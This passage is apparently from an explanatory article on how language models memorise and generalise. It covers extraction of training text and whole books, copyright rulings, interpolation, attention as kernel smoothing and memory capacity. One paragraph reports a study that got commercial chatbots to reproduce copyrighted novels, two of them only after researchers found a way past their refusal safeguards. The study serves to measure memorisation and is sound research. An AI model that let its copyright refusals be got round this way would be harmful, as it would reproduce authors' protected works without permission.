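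They applied this scheme to the Pythia models, for which other researchers had already listed every extractable passage. Recitation was the majority at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.5 per cent of the extractable passages in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, to 11.3 per cent in the largest, with 12 billion. The larger models' advantage was in remembering rarer text. Reconstruction hardly grew, which suggests that even the smallest models had learned to continue simple templates.

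Prashanth and colleagues used the scheme to predict which passages a model would memorise. It did better than a single formula for all passages, and better than an equally complicated three-way division that a computer search had selected.

Recollection is the least secure of the three categories because it contains whatever the other two leave out. Many of its passages are legal or religious texts, which probably appear in the corpus in many slightly different forms that exact counts would miss. In the Pile, the collection of text used to train the Pythia models, Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30 per cent of duplicated sequences also had at least one near-copy that differed by no more than four tokens. Some apparent recollections of rare text may therefore be mosaic memories of common text. However, Prashanth and colleagues found that recollection candidates with more close matches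 in the corpus were no more likely to be memorised, and were sometimes less likely. It remains uncertain how often a model memorises a passage that appears only once or twice, in any form, in its training data.

### Whole books

Authors suing AI companies tend to describe language models as copying machines, while the companies say their models hold only statistical correlations. Cooper and colleagues tested these claims on 200 books and 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They chose half of the books at random and picked the rest deliberately, including popular novels and works by authors who were suing Meta. All 200 came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used to train models.

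The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time, testing a new passage at each step. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 overlapping passages. They calculated what share of each book's characters fell within some passage that the model could complete with at least a given probability. The table shows this share for two novels and three models, all trained on data that included Books3. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

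| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% probability | Same book, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | Same book, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Memorisation depends heavily on both the book and the model. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B could complete only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from Books3, but it had memorised a few books, including *1984*, almost entirely. The most likely reason is that excerpts of popular books also appear all over the web, although that doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 memorised so much more of *Harry Potter* than Llama 1 did.

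To check whether the models could simply have guessed the right words, Cooper and colleagues tested them on novels published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained. In one novel, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage had a probability as high as 10⁻¹³ per cent, a trillionth of the threshold for extraction. General knowledge of English and of novels didn't bring the models close to an exact match.

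In a further experiment, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the *Harry Potter* novel and let it continue from its own output. It generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 (1 is a perfect match). Their software helped slightly by supplying chapter headings where the model would otherwise have stopped. Even so, the prompt was so short and the output so long that the book would easily pass the compression test.

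A failed extraction is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The same model could complete about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with prompts of 50 tokens and nearly 80 per cent with prompts of 800 tokens. The test with shorter prompts had therefore missed most of the text the model had memorised.

Commercial chatbots are harder to test, because outsiders cannot see their probabilities and developers train them to refuse requests for copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening, asked it to continue, and then repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text when asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers found a way past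 their safeguards. The results below are for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and include only stretches of at least 100 words that match the book almost exactly and come in the right order.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest stretch, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

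As a control, the researchers also tested the models on *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel released digitally on 31 July 2025, after the developers had finished collecting training data for all four. None of the models could continue its opening. The developers don't publish their training data, so this control and the length of the matches are the main evidence that the models were recalling the older books.

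The figures don't rank the models, because each comes from the most successful run and the settings differed between models. GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter, and the researchers obtained more text by starting from later chapters. *Harry Potter* is unusual, since most attempts on other books recovered 10 per cent or less. The researchers were trying to provoke copying, so their results don't show how often it happens in everyday replies. Newer models have replaced all four.

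The same study contains a case of recall that word-for-word tests miss. GPT-4.1 recovered none of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* by the researchers' measure, but its continuation had the same characters in the same scene, with pale figures coming out of the trees to fight a young lord. These details don't follow from general patterns of English. The model was recalling something about the book, or about the many summaries and discussions of it, but not Martin's sentences.

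### Do the weights contain the book?

A. Feder Cooper, who worked on both book studies, and the law professor James Grimmelmann say that a model contains a novel if it can generate nearly all of it. Their paper *The Files are in the Computer* (2025), which Cooper and colleagues quote, argues that memorised text must be encoded in the parameters because "there is nowhere else it could be". The prompt supplied only a few words, and the model had no other source.

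Liu and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, are wary of the word "contain". They say in a footnote that by "memorised" they don't mean that a model contains its training data in the sense that anyone could retrieve any item without special software. This is compatible with Cooper and Grimmelmann's argument, which concerns only the passages that a model has memorised. People ordinarily say that a compressed file contains a text, even though it also takes software to make that text readable.

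A system can generate a text without containing it. Levesque's pamphlet on addition can be used to produce 10²⁰⁰ different sums, but it doesn't list them. A language model that samples from its whole vocabulary also has a tiny chance of producing any text, including novels nobody has written yet. The *Harry Potter* case is different because no general rule leads from the first few words to the rest of the book, and because the models don't come close to reproducing novels published after their training. The information about that book must have come from training and must now be in the parameters. In that sense the model contains the book, though it may contain other books only in fragments or not at all.

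Copyright law may use a different test. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) argue that courts applying current American law will most likely take a functional approach, finding that a model contains a copy of a work only if it is straightforward to get the work out. A book that is fully encoded but very hard to extract would then probably not count as a copy. Lemley and Cooper consider this outcome unsatisfying as policy. Lemley is a law professor who previously represented Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases, but he had no clients by July 2026.

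In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite conclusions about whether a model can itself contain or be a copy of a work. In a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, a regional court in Munich found that ChatGPT's model contained copies of song lyrics, which had also appeared in its output. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The German ruling was under appeal in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues. American courts have rejected the claim that a model is automatically a derivative of everything in its training data but, according to Lemley and Cooper, have not yet decided whether a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it.

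The two rulings concern different models, different kinds of work and different national laws, so they don't directly contradict each other as findings of fact, and neither could settle the matter for language models in general. The evidence from the 200 books suggests that a court would have to look at each work and each model separately. Cooper and colleagues conclude that claims about memorisation are therefore poorly suited to class actions, in which one case covers thousands of authors.

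## What interpolation means

People who play down language models often say that they "only interpolate", meaning they fill the gaps between texts they have already seen. In everyday mathematics, interpolating means estimating a value between known values, such as the square of 46 from the squares of 45 and 47. Neural network researchers use the word in at least three senses, and a model can interpolate in one sense but not the others.

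### Three senses of the word

In one sense, a model interpolates its training data if it fits every training example exactly, so that its training loss is zero. This definition covers only the training examples, so a model could reproduce the squares of 45, 47 and 49 perfectly and still give any answer for 46.

Language models can reach this state, but developers normally train them in ways that prevent it. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, trained a model with 247 million parameters on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. They used dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and the training loss stayed well above zero. Without dropout, the same kind of model reached zero loss. It had memorised the entire corpus, but it was much worse at predicting Wikipedia text it hadn't seen, with a perplexity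 of 28.6 against 18.0 for the model trained with dropout. (Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 18 means that the next token is about as hard to guess as one of 18 equally likely options.) Some very large networks, however, generalise well despite fitting their training data exactly.

In another sense, a new case counts as interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training cases, and as extrapolation if it lies outside. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. For nails in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. More exactly, it is the set of all weighted averages of the points, with weights that are zero or positive and add up to 1. The hull of 45, 47 and 49 is every number from 45 to 49, so 46 is inside and 1,000 is far outside. Extrapolation in this sense isn't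 always harder, because a blend of three stored squares can give the correct square of 1,000 if negative weights are allowed.

In the remaining sense, interpolation means using similar cases to answer a new one, usually giving more weight to those that are more similar. Only this sense describes how a system arrives at its answer.

### Inside or outside the hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that new cases almost never fall among the old ones when the data has more than about 100 dimensions. A dimension here is one of the numbers that describe a case, so a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions.

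A new point falls outside the convex hull of the training points if it is more extreme than all of them in some direction. Suppose there are 1,000 training points, each described by 1,000 unrelated measurements. The chance that a new point has the highest or lowest value on a given measurement is only 2 in 1,001, but the chance that it does so on at least one of them is about 86 per cent. The chance that it falls outside the hull is higher still, because being the most extreme on some combination of measurements also puts it outside.

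For points spread evenly through a ball with d dimensions, Balestriero and his co-authors cite a theorem that a new point will almost certainly fall outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds roughly

2^(d/2) ÷ d.

For 100 dimensions this is about 11 trillion points, and for 200 it is about 6 × 10²⁷. Real images aren't spread evenly through a ball, but the researchers found the same pattern in three standard image collections. They also tested the 512 numbers that a trained image network calculates from each picture. When they used ten of these, chosen at random, 90 per cent of the new photographs from ImageNet lay inside the hull of about a million training photographs. With 20 numbers the share was 26 per cent, and with 30 it was 1 per cent. They concluded that today's models nearly always extrapolate, and that a point lying outside the hull doesn't indicate that a model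 will perform poorly on it.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted the arithmetic but rejected the conclusion. He trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and everyday objects. The last hidden layer, just before the network picks a category, described each image with 128 numbers. He then trained an autoencoder, a second network that compresses those 128 numbers into a few and reconstructs them as well as it can. Eight numbers, and sometimes only four, were enough for the original network to classify the reconstructions as accurately as before. Nearly all the new images lay inside the hull of the training images in this compressed space, though not in the 128-number layer itself.

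The two findings are compatible because bending a space can change whether one point lies between others. A town halfway along a winding road is between the towns at either end when measured along the road, but it may be far from the straight line that joins them. The autoencoder measures position along a curve, like the road, while a convex hull in the original layer uses straight lines.

Bonnasse-Gahot also tested whether being inside the hull matters. He compressed the images to 16 numbers each, which left only about half the new ones inside the hull, and compared the two groups. Distance to the nearest training image was a far better predictor of correct classification than being inside or outside the hull. An image just outside the hull but close to a training image was more likely to be classified correctly than one inside the hull but far from any training image. In most of his set-ups,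 this effect was stronger in the better networks.

The slogan that models only interpolate therefore means very little if "interpolate" refers to being inside the hull. The same image can be inside or outside depending on which numbers describe it, and its position doesn't reliably predict whether a network will make a mistake. Both studies used images, which begin as lists of numbers. A prompt has no position until a model assigns one, so the choice of numbers matters even more for text. The finding about distance gives the slogan more content, since it suggests that networks do best near their training examples, but what counts as "near" depends on how a network represents each case.

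### From a cat to a dog

Early language models had no notion of nearness between words. They were tables of n-gram counts, which predicted the next word from the previous two or so. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, illustrate the problem with two sentences:

- The cat is walking in the bedroom
- A dog was running in a room

The two sentences share only the word "in". If the corpus contains the first sentence and nothing else that resembles the second, every three-word run in the second has a count of zero, so the table gives that sentence a probability of zero. Longer runs make this problem worse because even fewer of them occur in the corpus.

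The usual remedy was to fall back on shorter runs of words when a longer one had never appeared in the training text. Bengio and his co-authors describe this as producing new sentences by "gluing" together short overlapping pieces of that text. This avoided zero probabilities, but the method still treated "dog" as no more similar to "cat" than to "Tuesday".

Their own model gave each word a vector, a list of 30 to 100 numbers. A neural network took the vectors of the preceding words and calculated a probability for every possible next word. Training adjusted the vectors along with the network's other parameters. Words that occur in similar surroundings, such as "cat" and "dog", get similar adjustments, so their vectors end up close together. A small change in the network's input also changes its output only slightly, so training on the sentence about the cat raises the probability of the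 sentence about the dog too.

One training sentence can support many others in this way. In the example, every word except "in" has a counterpart, so the two sets of words give 2⁶ = 64 sentences. With ten similar words for each of those six positions, there would be a million.

The vectors have to be close in ways that suit the task. Bengio and colleagues first tried fixed vectors, calculated in advance from how often words occur near each other, but these didn't work. When the model instead learned the vectors together with its predictions, it beat the best n-gram tables of the time. Averaging its predictions with those of an n-gram table improved the results further, which suggests that exact counts still held some information that the network had smoothed away.

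If the space between word vectors carries information, a model should also respond sensibly to vectors that belong to no word. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) tested this in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, using an artificial language of 250 tokens. Tokens of type M always came before tokens of type N, and tokens of type P before tokens of type Q. The researchers averaged the vectors of all the M tokens, did the same for the P tokens, and gave the model vectors from points along the line between the two averages. Early in training, the model predicted N for vectors near the M end and Q for those near the P end, and its predictions changed smoothly in between.

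The largest of their three models lost this structure when much longer training led it to memorise heavily. After 500,000 steps on a small set of 8,000 short sequences, it gave N a very low probability even at the exact centre of the M tokens, although it still mostly predicted the right type after real M tokens. The result shows that such a loss can happen, but not that it happens in commercial systems, because the models were tiny and developers of large models don't normally repeat the same text so often.

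### One dial from recall to blending

Statisticians have a simple formula for answering from similar cases. Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson published it independently in 1964, and its usual name is kernel smoothing. The kernel is a function that turns the distance between two cases into a weight, with larger weights for smaller distances. To predict the next token, the system needs a store of contexts from the corpus, each with the token that followed it. It then calculates

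probability of a token = total weight of the stored contexts that it followed ÷ total weight of all stored contexts.

A common choice of kernel is the Gaussian, or bell curve, in which a context at distance d gets the weight

e^(−d² ÷ 2h²).

The number h is the width of the curve. It determines how quickly the weights fall with distance.

Suppose the prompt is "The dog slept in the" and the store has three contexts, at assumed distances of 1, 2 and 3. The table gives each context's share of the total weight.

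| Stored context | Next token | Distance | Share at width 0.3 | Share at width 1 | Share at width 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat slept in the | kitchen | 1 | 0.9999999 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| The dog ran in the | garden | 2 | 0.00000006 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| A fox hid in the | garden | 3 | Practically 0 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

At width 0.3, the system in effect finds the nearest stored context and outputs its next token, "kitchen". At width 2, the two more distant contexts together outweigh the nearest one, and "garden" becomes the more probable token, with probability 0.51. At very large widths, every stored context counts equally, whatever the prompt. If the exact prompt is in the store, its distance is 0, and a narrow kernel reproduces what followed it.

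One adjustable number, the width, thus takes the system smoothly from recall to blending. Changing the width adjusts a single method and cannot turn it into every other one, so the lack of a sharp break does not show that recall and generalisation are the same in kind. The weights are all positive and add up to 1, so the result always lies inside the convex hull of the stored answers. A smoother that stores the squares 2025, 2209 and 2401 can never output more than 2401, at any width, so it cannot give the square of 1,000.

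### Attention as smoothing over the prompt

Current language models contain something very like this formula. Almost all of them are transformers, a network design that relies on an operation called attention. For every token in the prompt, the network calculates three vectors, the query, the key and the value. To update its information about a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. When "it" refers to a cat mentioned earlier in the sentence, most of the weight for "it" may fall on "cat". *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) uses this example and describes attention as a kernel smoother whose kernel is learned.

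The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes the same identification in online notes, *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023). He traces the first published statement of it to Tsai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*. A little algebra shows how close the match is. Apart from a scaling factor, the weight of a key k for a query q is e^(q·k), where q·k means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. This can be rewritten as

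e^(q·k) = e^(−|q − k|² ÷ 2) × e^(|q|² ÷ 2) × e^(|k|² ÷ 2).

The first factor is a Gaussian kernel of width 1, applied to the distance between the query and the key. The second is the same for every key, so it cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to 1. The third gives extra weight to longer keys. *DiScoFormer* (2025) proves a version of this result, and notes that attention is exact Gaussian smoothing when all keys have the same length. *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (2023) shows that with suitable parameters attention can reproduce any Gaussian smoother of this type.

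Training can also concentrate the weights on the best match by making the queries and keys larger. A transformer has many sets of queries, keys and values, called attention heads, that work in parallel. Some heads can copy a single earlier token, while others average over many.

None of this shows that a language model smooths over its training corpus, because the stored cases in attention are the tokens of the prompt. Shalizi first sketches a system that finds training contexts similar to the current one and averages what came next. He then points out that real models don't work this way, since they no longer have the training data.

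Attention is also only one of the operations in a transformer. After each round of averaging, further layers transform the results in ways no average could, and the network repeats this cycle many times, so the final output needn't lie in the convex hull of anything in the prompt. Shalizi adds that the comparison doesn't diminish the achievement. He writes that researchers worked with kernel methods for years and nobody got results anywhere near those of modern language models.

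### A language model with its corpus attached

Khandelwal and colleagues built a system that smooths over its corpus. They ran the whole corpus through their trained Wikipedia model once more. At each position they saved the 1,024 numbers the model used to represent the context, and the token that came next. Given a new context, the system finds the 1,024 nearest entries in this store, weights them with a Gaussian kernel and adds up the weights for each token. It then mixes the result with the ordinary model's prediction. The best mixture gave the stored entries a weight of one quarter and the ordinary model three quarters.

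Adding the store to the ordinary model reduced perplexity on new text from 18.65 to 16.12 without further training. Some of the paper's examples resemble the narrow end of the dial and others the wide end. For each of three examples, the table shows the shares of three stored contexts and the probabilities that the store and the ordinary model gave to the correct next word.

| Correct next word | Shares of three stored contexts | Probability from the store | Probability from the ordinary model |
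|---|---|---|---|
| development | 0.998, 0.0001, 0.00003 | 0.998 | 0.124 |
| Carmen | 0.356, 0.094, 0.069 | 0.624 | 0.167 |
| develops | 0.031, 0.029, 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.007 |

The first example comes from an article about a nineteenth-century rugby team from New Zealand, and breaks off at "having made a significant impact on the". Other sentences in the corpus contain "impact on the", but nearly all the weight goes to one about the captain of the same team, who "had a lasting impact on the development" of something, so the smoother is recalling a single passage. The second example breaks off after "Bizet's", and several passages about operas support "Carmen". In the third, about a mushroom, the weight is spread almost equally over a great many contexts. The kernel's formula is the same in all three examples, and whether the smoother recalls one passage or blends several depends on the number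 of close neighbours.

The experiment shows that a system which answers from stored cases can predict new text well if it has a good measure of similarity. It doesn't show that an ordinary language model works this way. If it did, a separate store of the same corpus would have added little. The ordinary model gave "development" a probability of only 0.124, although the passage about the captain had been in its training data. The experiment also dates from 2019, and its model was tiny by today's standards.

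### Every trained network as a kernel machine

In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos makes the much broader claim that any model trained by gradient descent, whatever its design, is approximately equivalent to a kernel machine. Gradient descent is the process of repeated small adjustments used in ordinary training. A kernel machine stores training examples and answers a new case by adding up contributions from them, each of which depends on how similar the example is to the new case. Unlike in kernel smoothing, the contributions may be negative and needn't form an average. In his view, the parameters are the training examples laid on top of one another, which contradicts the usual idea that deep networks discover new ways of representing their data.

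The reasoning behind the claim can be followed one training step at a time.

1. Each example in the training data pushes the parameters in the direction that would reduce the model's loss on that example.
2. Moving the parameters also changes the model's output for any other input, such as a prompt that someone will write next year.
3. The change from one small step is therefore a sum with one term for each example. Each term depends on the model's current error on the example, and on how far an adjustment that helps with the example also shifts the output for the prompt.
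4. The finished model's output is its output before training plus all of these changes.

Two inputs count as similar, on this measure, if the same adjustments to the parameters affect the output for both.

The result is weaker evidence against rule learning than it sounds, because it also covers models that plainly follow a rule. Suppose a model has a single parameter a and answers every number x with a × x². Training starts with a at 0 and uses the squares of 45, 47 and 49, which bring a to 1. The model then squares any number correctly, including 1,000. Domingos's argument applies to this model exactly. The similarity of two numbers x and y is x² × y², and the answer for 1,000 is a sum of contributions from the three training examples. But on this measure 49 is more similar to 1,000 than to itself, so "similar" no longer means "near", and the sum over examples is a longer way of writing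 the squaring rule.

For a deep network, the measure of similarity also changes during training as the parameters change. Calculating an answer from the examples would require the whole history of the training, which the finished model doesn't contain. Domingos's equation shows how each example contributed to the parameters, but it doesn't describe the calculation the network performs when it replies. To conclude from it that networks merely match stored examples would be what Millière and Buckner call the Redescription Fallacy.

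### Memories of sentences never seen

Researchers who study associative memory try to explain recall and generalisation with one mechanism. An associative memory is a network that restores a stored pattern from a damaged or incomplete copy. The best-known design is John Hopfield's, from 1982. The network's state changes step by step until it settles on a stable pattern, called an attractor. The starting states that lead to an attractor are its basin of attraction. Pham's doctoral thesis, *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), also describes newer designs in which each step amounts to kernel smoothing. The network compares its current state with every stored pattern, moves to their weighted average, and repeats the process from there.

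To see what the repetition does, suppose the stored patterns are the numbers 0 and 1, and the network starts at 0.3. With a Gaussian kernel of width 0.3, it moves to about 0.10, then 0.01, and settles at 0.004, so it recalls the nearer pattern almost perfectly. With a width of 2, it moves to 0.49 and settles at 0.50, which is a blend of the two patterns.

Networks that have to store too many patterns also settle on blends of this kind. Pham argues that creativity begins with these "spurious states", which researchers long treated as faults. He studied image generators called diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in stages. Models trained on few images reproduced those images. With more training data they began to produce blends that matched no training image, and with more still they produced a wide variety of new images. He says that the blends mark the onset of generalisation,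 but that he hasn't shown that they cause it.

Pham, Zaki and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to text in *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data*. Their models start with a string of random tokens and repeatedly revise the whole string, whereas most chatbots write one token at a time. The researchers trained models with 24 million to 384 million parameters on different fractions of a standard collection of sentences. They then replaced some of the tokens in a sentence with random ones and counted how many of the original tokens the model restored.

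Models trained on a small fraction of the data restored their training sentences perfectly, but failed on new sentences and changed tokens that had not been damaged. As the training data grew, the models became worse at restoring training sentences and better at restoring new ones, until the two rates were the same. Larger models needed more data to reach that point. A model can't have memorised a new sentence, so once the rates are equal, its success on training sentences needn't depend on having memorised them.

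The researchers describe this as retrieving unseen data, which stretches the ordinary meaning of "retrieve". They acknowledge that a high rate on new sentences doesn't prove the model has formed basins around them, since predicting each missing token well from the others would produce the same figures. They keep the term partly because the model usually returns to something close to the original sentence. The rates also don't measure how likely a model is to produce a given training sentence when it starts from noise. The models tested are also far smaller than commercial ones. At most, the study supports the idea that memory and generalisation can arise from the same process. It doesn't explain what the model has learned about language that lets it restore a sentence it wasn't trained on.

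### Where the similarity comes from

The main objection to calling any of these systems interpolators is that the measure of similarity is itself learned, and may do most of the computation. In an extreme case, a system could store a few hundred solved additions and answer a new one by copying the answer to the nearest. If its measure of distance compares digits, "27 + 58" is close to "27 + 59", and the system wrongly answers 86. If the measure instead places each problem on a line according to its total, "27 + 58" lands at 85, exactly where "40 + 45" is, and the stored answer is correct. The system still works by finding the nearest match, but the measure has already done the addition, and the store supplies only the digits to print.

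The learned measures in real models are far less complete, but some results from Khandelwal and colleagues show how much they contribute. Mixing in stored cases, matched by the model's own representation of the context, lowered perplexity on one set of test articles by 1.9 points. Mixing in n-gram counts, which match contexts by their exact words, lowered it by only 0.2. Mixing in the model that had memorised the whole corpus in its parameters lowered it by 0.1, apparently because memorising had made that model worse at representing which contexts were alike.

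The stored text also matters. In another experiment, the researchers kept the measure of similarity fixed and changed the amount of stored text. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.6 on new articles. When it could search a store of about 3 billion tokens, its perplexity fell to 13.7 without further training, which was better than the 15.2 of a model trained on all 3 billion. The stored cases helped most with names, facts and near-duplicates of training sentences. With a learned measure of similarity, a system can recognise that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" call for the same next words, but the measure doesn't supply the titles of the novels.

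## When storing examples gives way to learning rules

A language model without a separate store has to keep everything it learns in its parameters, including specific facts, such as the titles of Dickens's novels, and general patterns that apply to new text. The parameters can hold only a limited amount of information. Researchers have measured this limit by training small models on data whose information content is known, and have studied what happens when the data exceed it.

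### Dividing up what a model has learned

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) divides the information a model has acquired about its training data into unintended memorisation, which is information about the particular dataset, and generalisation, which is information about the process that produced the data, such as the English language or the rules of arithmetic. The paper's example is a training passage containing the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" and its answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376. As with a counting sequence, a model could complete this passage without having stored it, here by multiplying.

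Morris and colleagues measure information by compression. An encoder that uses a model's predictions needs about −log₂ p bits for a passage to which the model gives probability p, so better predictions mean a shorter code. They compare the trained model with a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of how such text is produced:

unintended memorisation = (bits needed with the reference model alone) − (bits needed with both models)

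When both models are available, the encoder uses whichever gives the passage the higher probability. The formula therefore comes to

log₂ (probability from the trained model ÷ probability from the reference model)

if the trained model's probability is higher, and to zero otherwise. If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻⁵⁰, the trained model has memorised 150 bits of it.

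The unintended memorisation measured for 2¹⁰⁰ depends heavily on the reference model. The answer has 31 digits, and 31 random digits take about 103 bits to encode. A reference model that can calculate powers needs almost no bits to encode the answer, so the formula gives nearly zero even for a trained model that has simply stored the digits. If the reference model cannot do arithmetic, the formula gives about 103 bits for any trained model that produces the answer, including one that multiplies. The formula measures what the trained model holds beyond the reference model, and cannot show how the trained model arrives at an answer.

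### Filling models with random strings

Random strings avoid the problem of choosing a reference model. If every token is an independent random choice, there is no pattern to learn, and the exact probability of each string is known. Morris and colleagues used strings of 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string 704 bits. They trained transformers with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on datasets of different sizes, making many passes over each.

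The models memorised small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the total amount memorised levelled off at a limit that depended on the model's size. One model with 6.9 million parameters reached a limit of about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings. Across all sizes, capacity was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the added precision was not used for memorisation.

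At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. Spread evenly over a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that is 0.002 bits per token. By Shannon's estimate of five bits per word, a token of English carries nearly 4 bits, so the model could store about one two-thousandth of the information in the corpus.

A model can still store some passages whole despite this average. At five bits per word, a 75,000-word novel contains about 375,000 bits, so a model with a capacity of 29 billion bits could hold about 77,000 such novels if it stored nothing else. The popular novels that researchers have extracted almost in full would take up very little of that space.

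Other experiments have given lower figures. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured about 2 bits per parameter with made-up biographies. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) found about the same figure with random facts in the form "Paris, capital of, France". *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) used strings of random zeros and ones, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) used arithmetic problems with random answers.

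| Study | Material to memorise | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of tokens | About 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Made-up biographies | About 2 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, larger datasets | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Song and Ye | Random answers to arithmetic problems | About 0.8 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random zeros and ones | 0.5 to 1 |

The studies used different network designs and training procedures, and repetition alone greatly affects how much a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100. Most passages in a real corpus appear far less often than that, so an ordinary model probably stores less than its capacity.

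Basareh and colleagues dispute the idea that capacity grows only in proportion to size. They tuned the training settings much more thoroughly than earlier researchers had, and looked for the narrowest network that could memorise a given number of facts. Its width grew only with the logarithm of that number. However, every person or place in their data had its own token with its own learned vector, and at the largest size these vectors made up 99 per cent of the parameters. When all the parameters were counted, capacity levelled off at a little over 2 bits per parameter, so the result doesn't show that parameters in general can hold much more than earlier estimates suggested.

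Applying any of these figures to a model with 8 billion parameters is a long extrapolation, since the models behind the 3.6-bit figure had at most 20 million. Morris and colleagues also trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but for a different test: using a model's loss to tell whether a passage was in its training data (random guessing scores 0.5). They used the ratio of capacity to data to choose three datasets on which the largest model was predicted to score 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. The actual scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96, which is indirect evidence that the capacity estimate holds at that size.

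### When the text no longer fits

A model can save space on real text, unlike on random strings, by learning patterns that many passages share. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with deduplicated web text. Unintended memorisation rose as they enlarged the dataset, until the data reached the model's capacity. Beyond that point, memorisation fell and the models became better at predicting new text.

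The size of the fall depends on the reference model, which stands in for the unknown true probabilities of English text. The researchers used two reference models, one of the same size trained on the whole dataset and a larger, more accurate one that they call the oracle. Both had been trained on the passages in question. If the oracle has memorised a famous verse, the formula can give zero for that verse even when the smaller model can recite it. The formula also gives zero for every passage that the oracle predicts better than the smaller model does, so part of the measured fall reflects the oracle's greater size.

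A result that doesn't depend on a reference model supports the same conclusion. Models trained on very small datasets could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens, but those trained on the largest completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen. Their few successes didn't depend on having seen the particular passage. The researchers had removed duplicates, so this finding doesn't extend to text that a corpus repeats many times.

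The experiments also showed double descent, a pattern in which the error on new cases falls, rises near the point where a model can only just fit its training data, and then falls again. The models' predictions of new text got worse as the size of the training set approached their capacity, then improved rapidly once it exceeded that capacity. Morris and colleagues suggest that this improvement occurs because a model without room to store each passage separately must use the same parameters for many passages, and the information those passages share also helps it predict new text.

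Some networks generalise well even though they could store all their training examples, so limited capacity cannot fully explain why networks shift from storing examples to learning rules. Experiments on arithmetic show this most clearly.

### From a table to a rule

Modular arithmetic works like a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 50 = 37, because 150 is 37 more than a full turn. The addition table for this clock has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Researchers typically train a small transformer on some of the entries and test it on the rest. A lookup table of the training entries would fail on the rest. Copying the nearest entry would also fail, because 100 + 49 has a different answer from 100 + 50.

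In some experiments, a network soon solves all its training problems but keeps failing on unseen ones for a long time. With further training on the same problems, it eventually solves nearly all the unseen ones too. Alethea Power and colleagues described this delayed generalisation in 2022 and named it grokking.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues examined networks trained on modular addition. Song and Ye report that the team found "Fourier circuits", parts of a network that calculate with sine and cosine waves. These circuits formed before accuracy on the unseen problems improved, so the test results changed later, and more suddenly, than the network's internal workings.

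A trigonometric procedure can do this task using waves, because adding on a clock is the same as turning through an angle.

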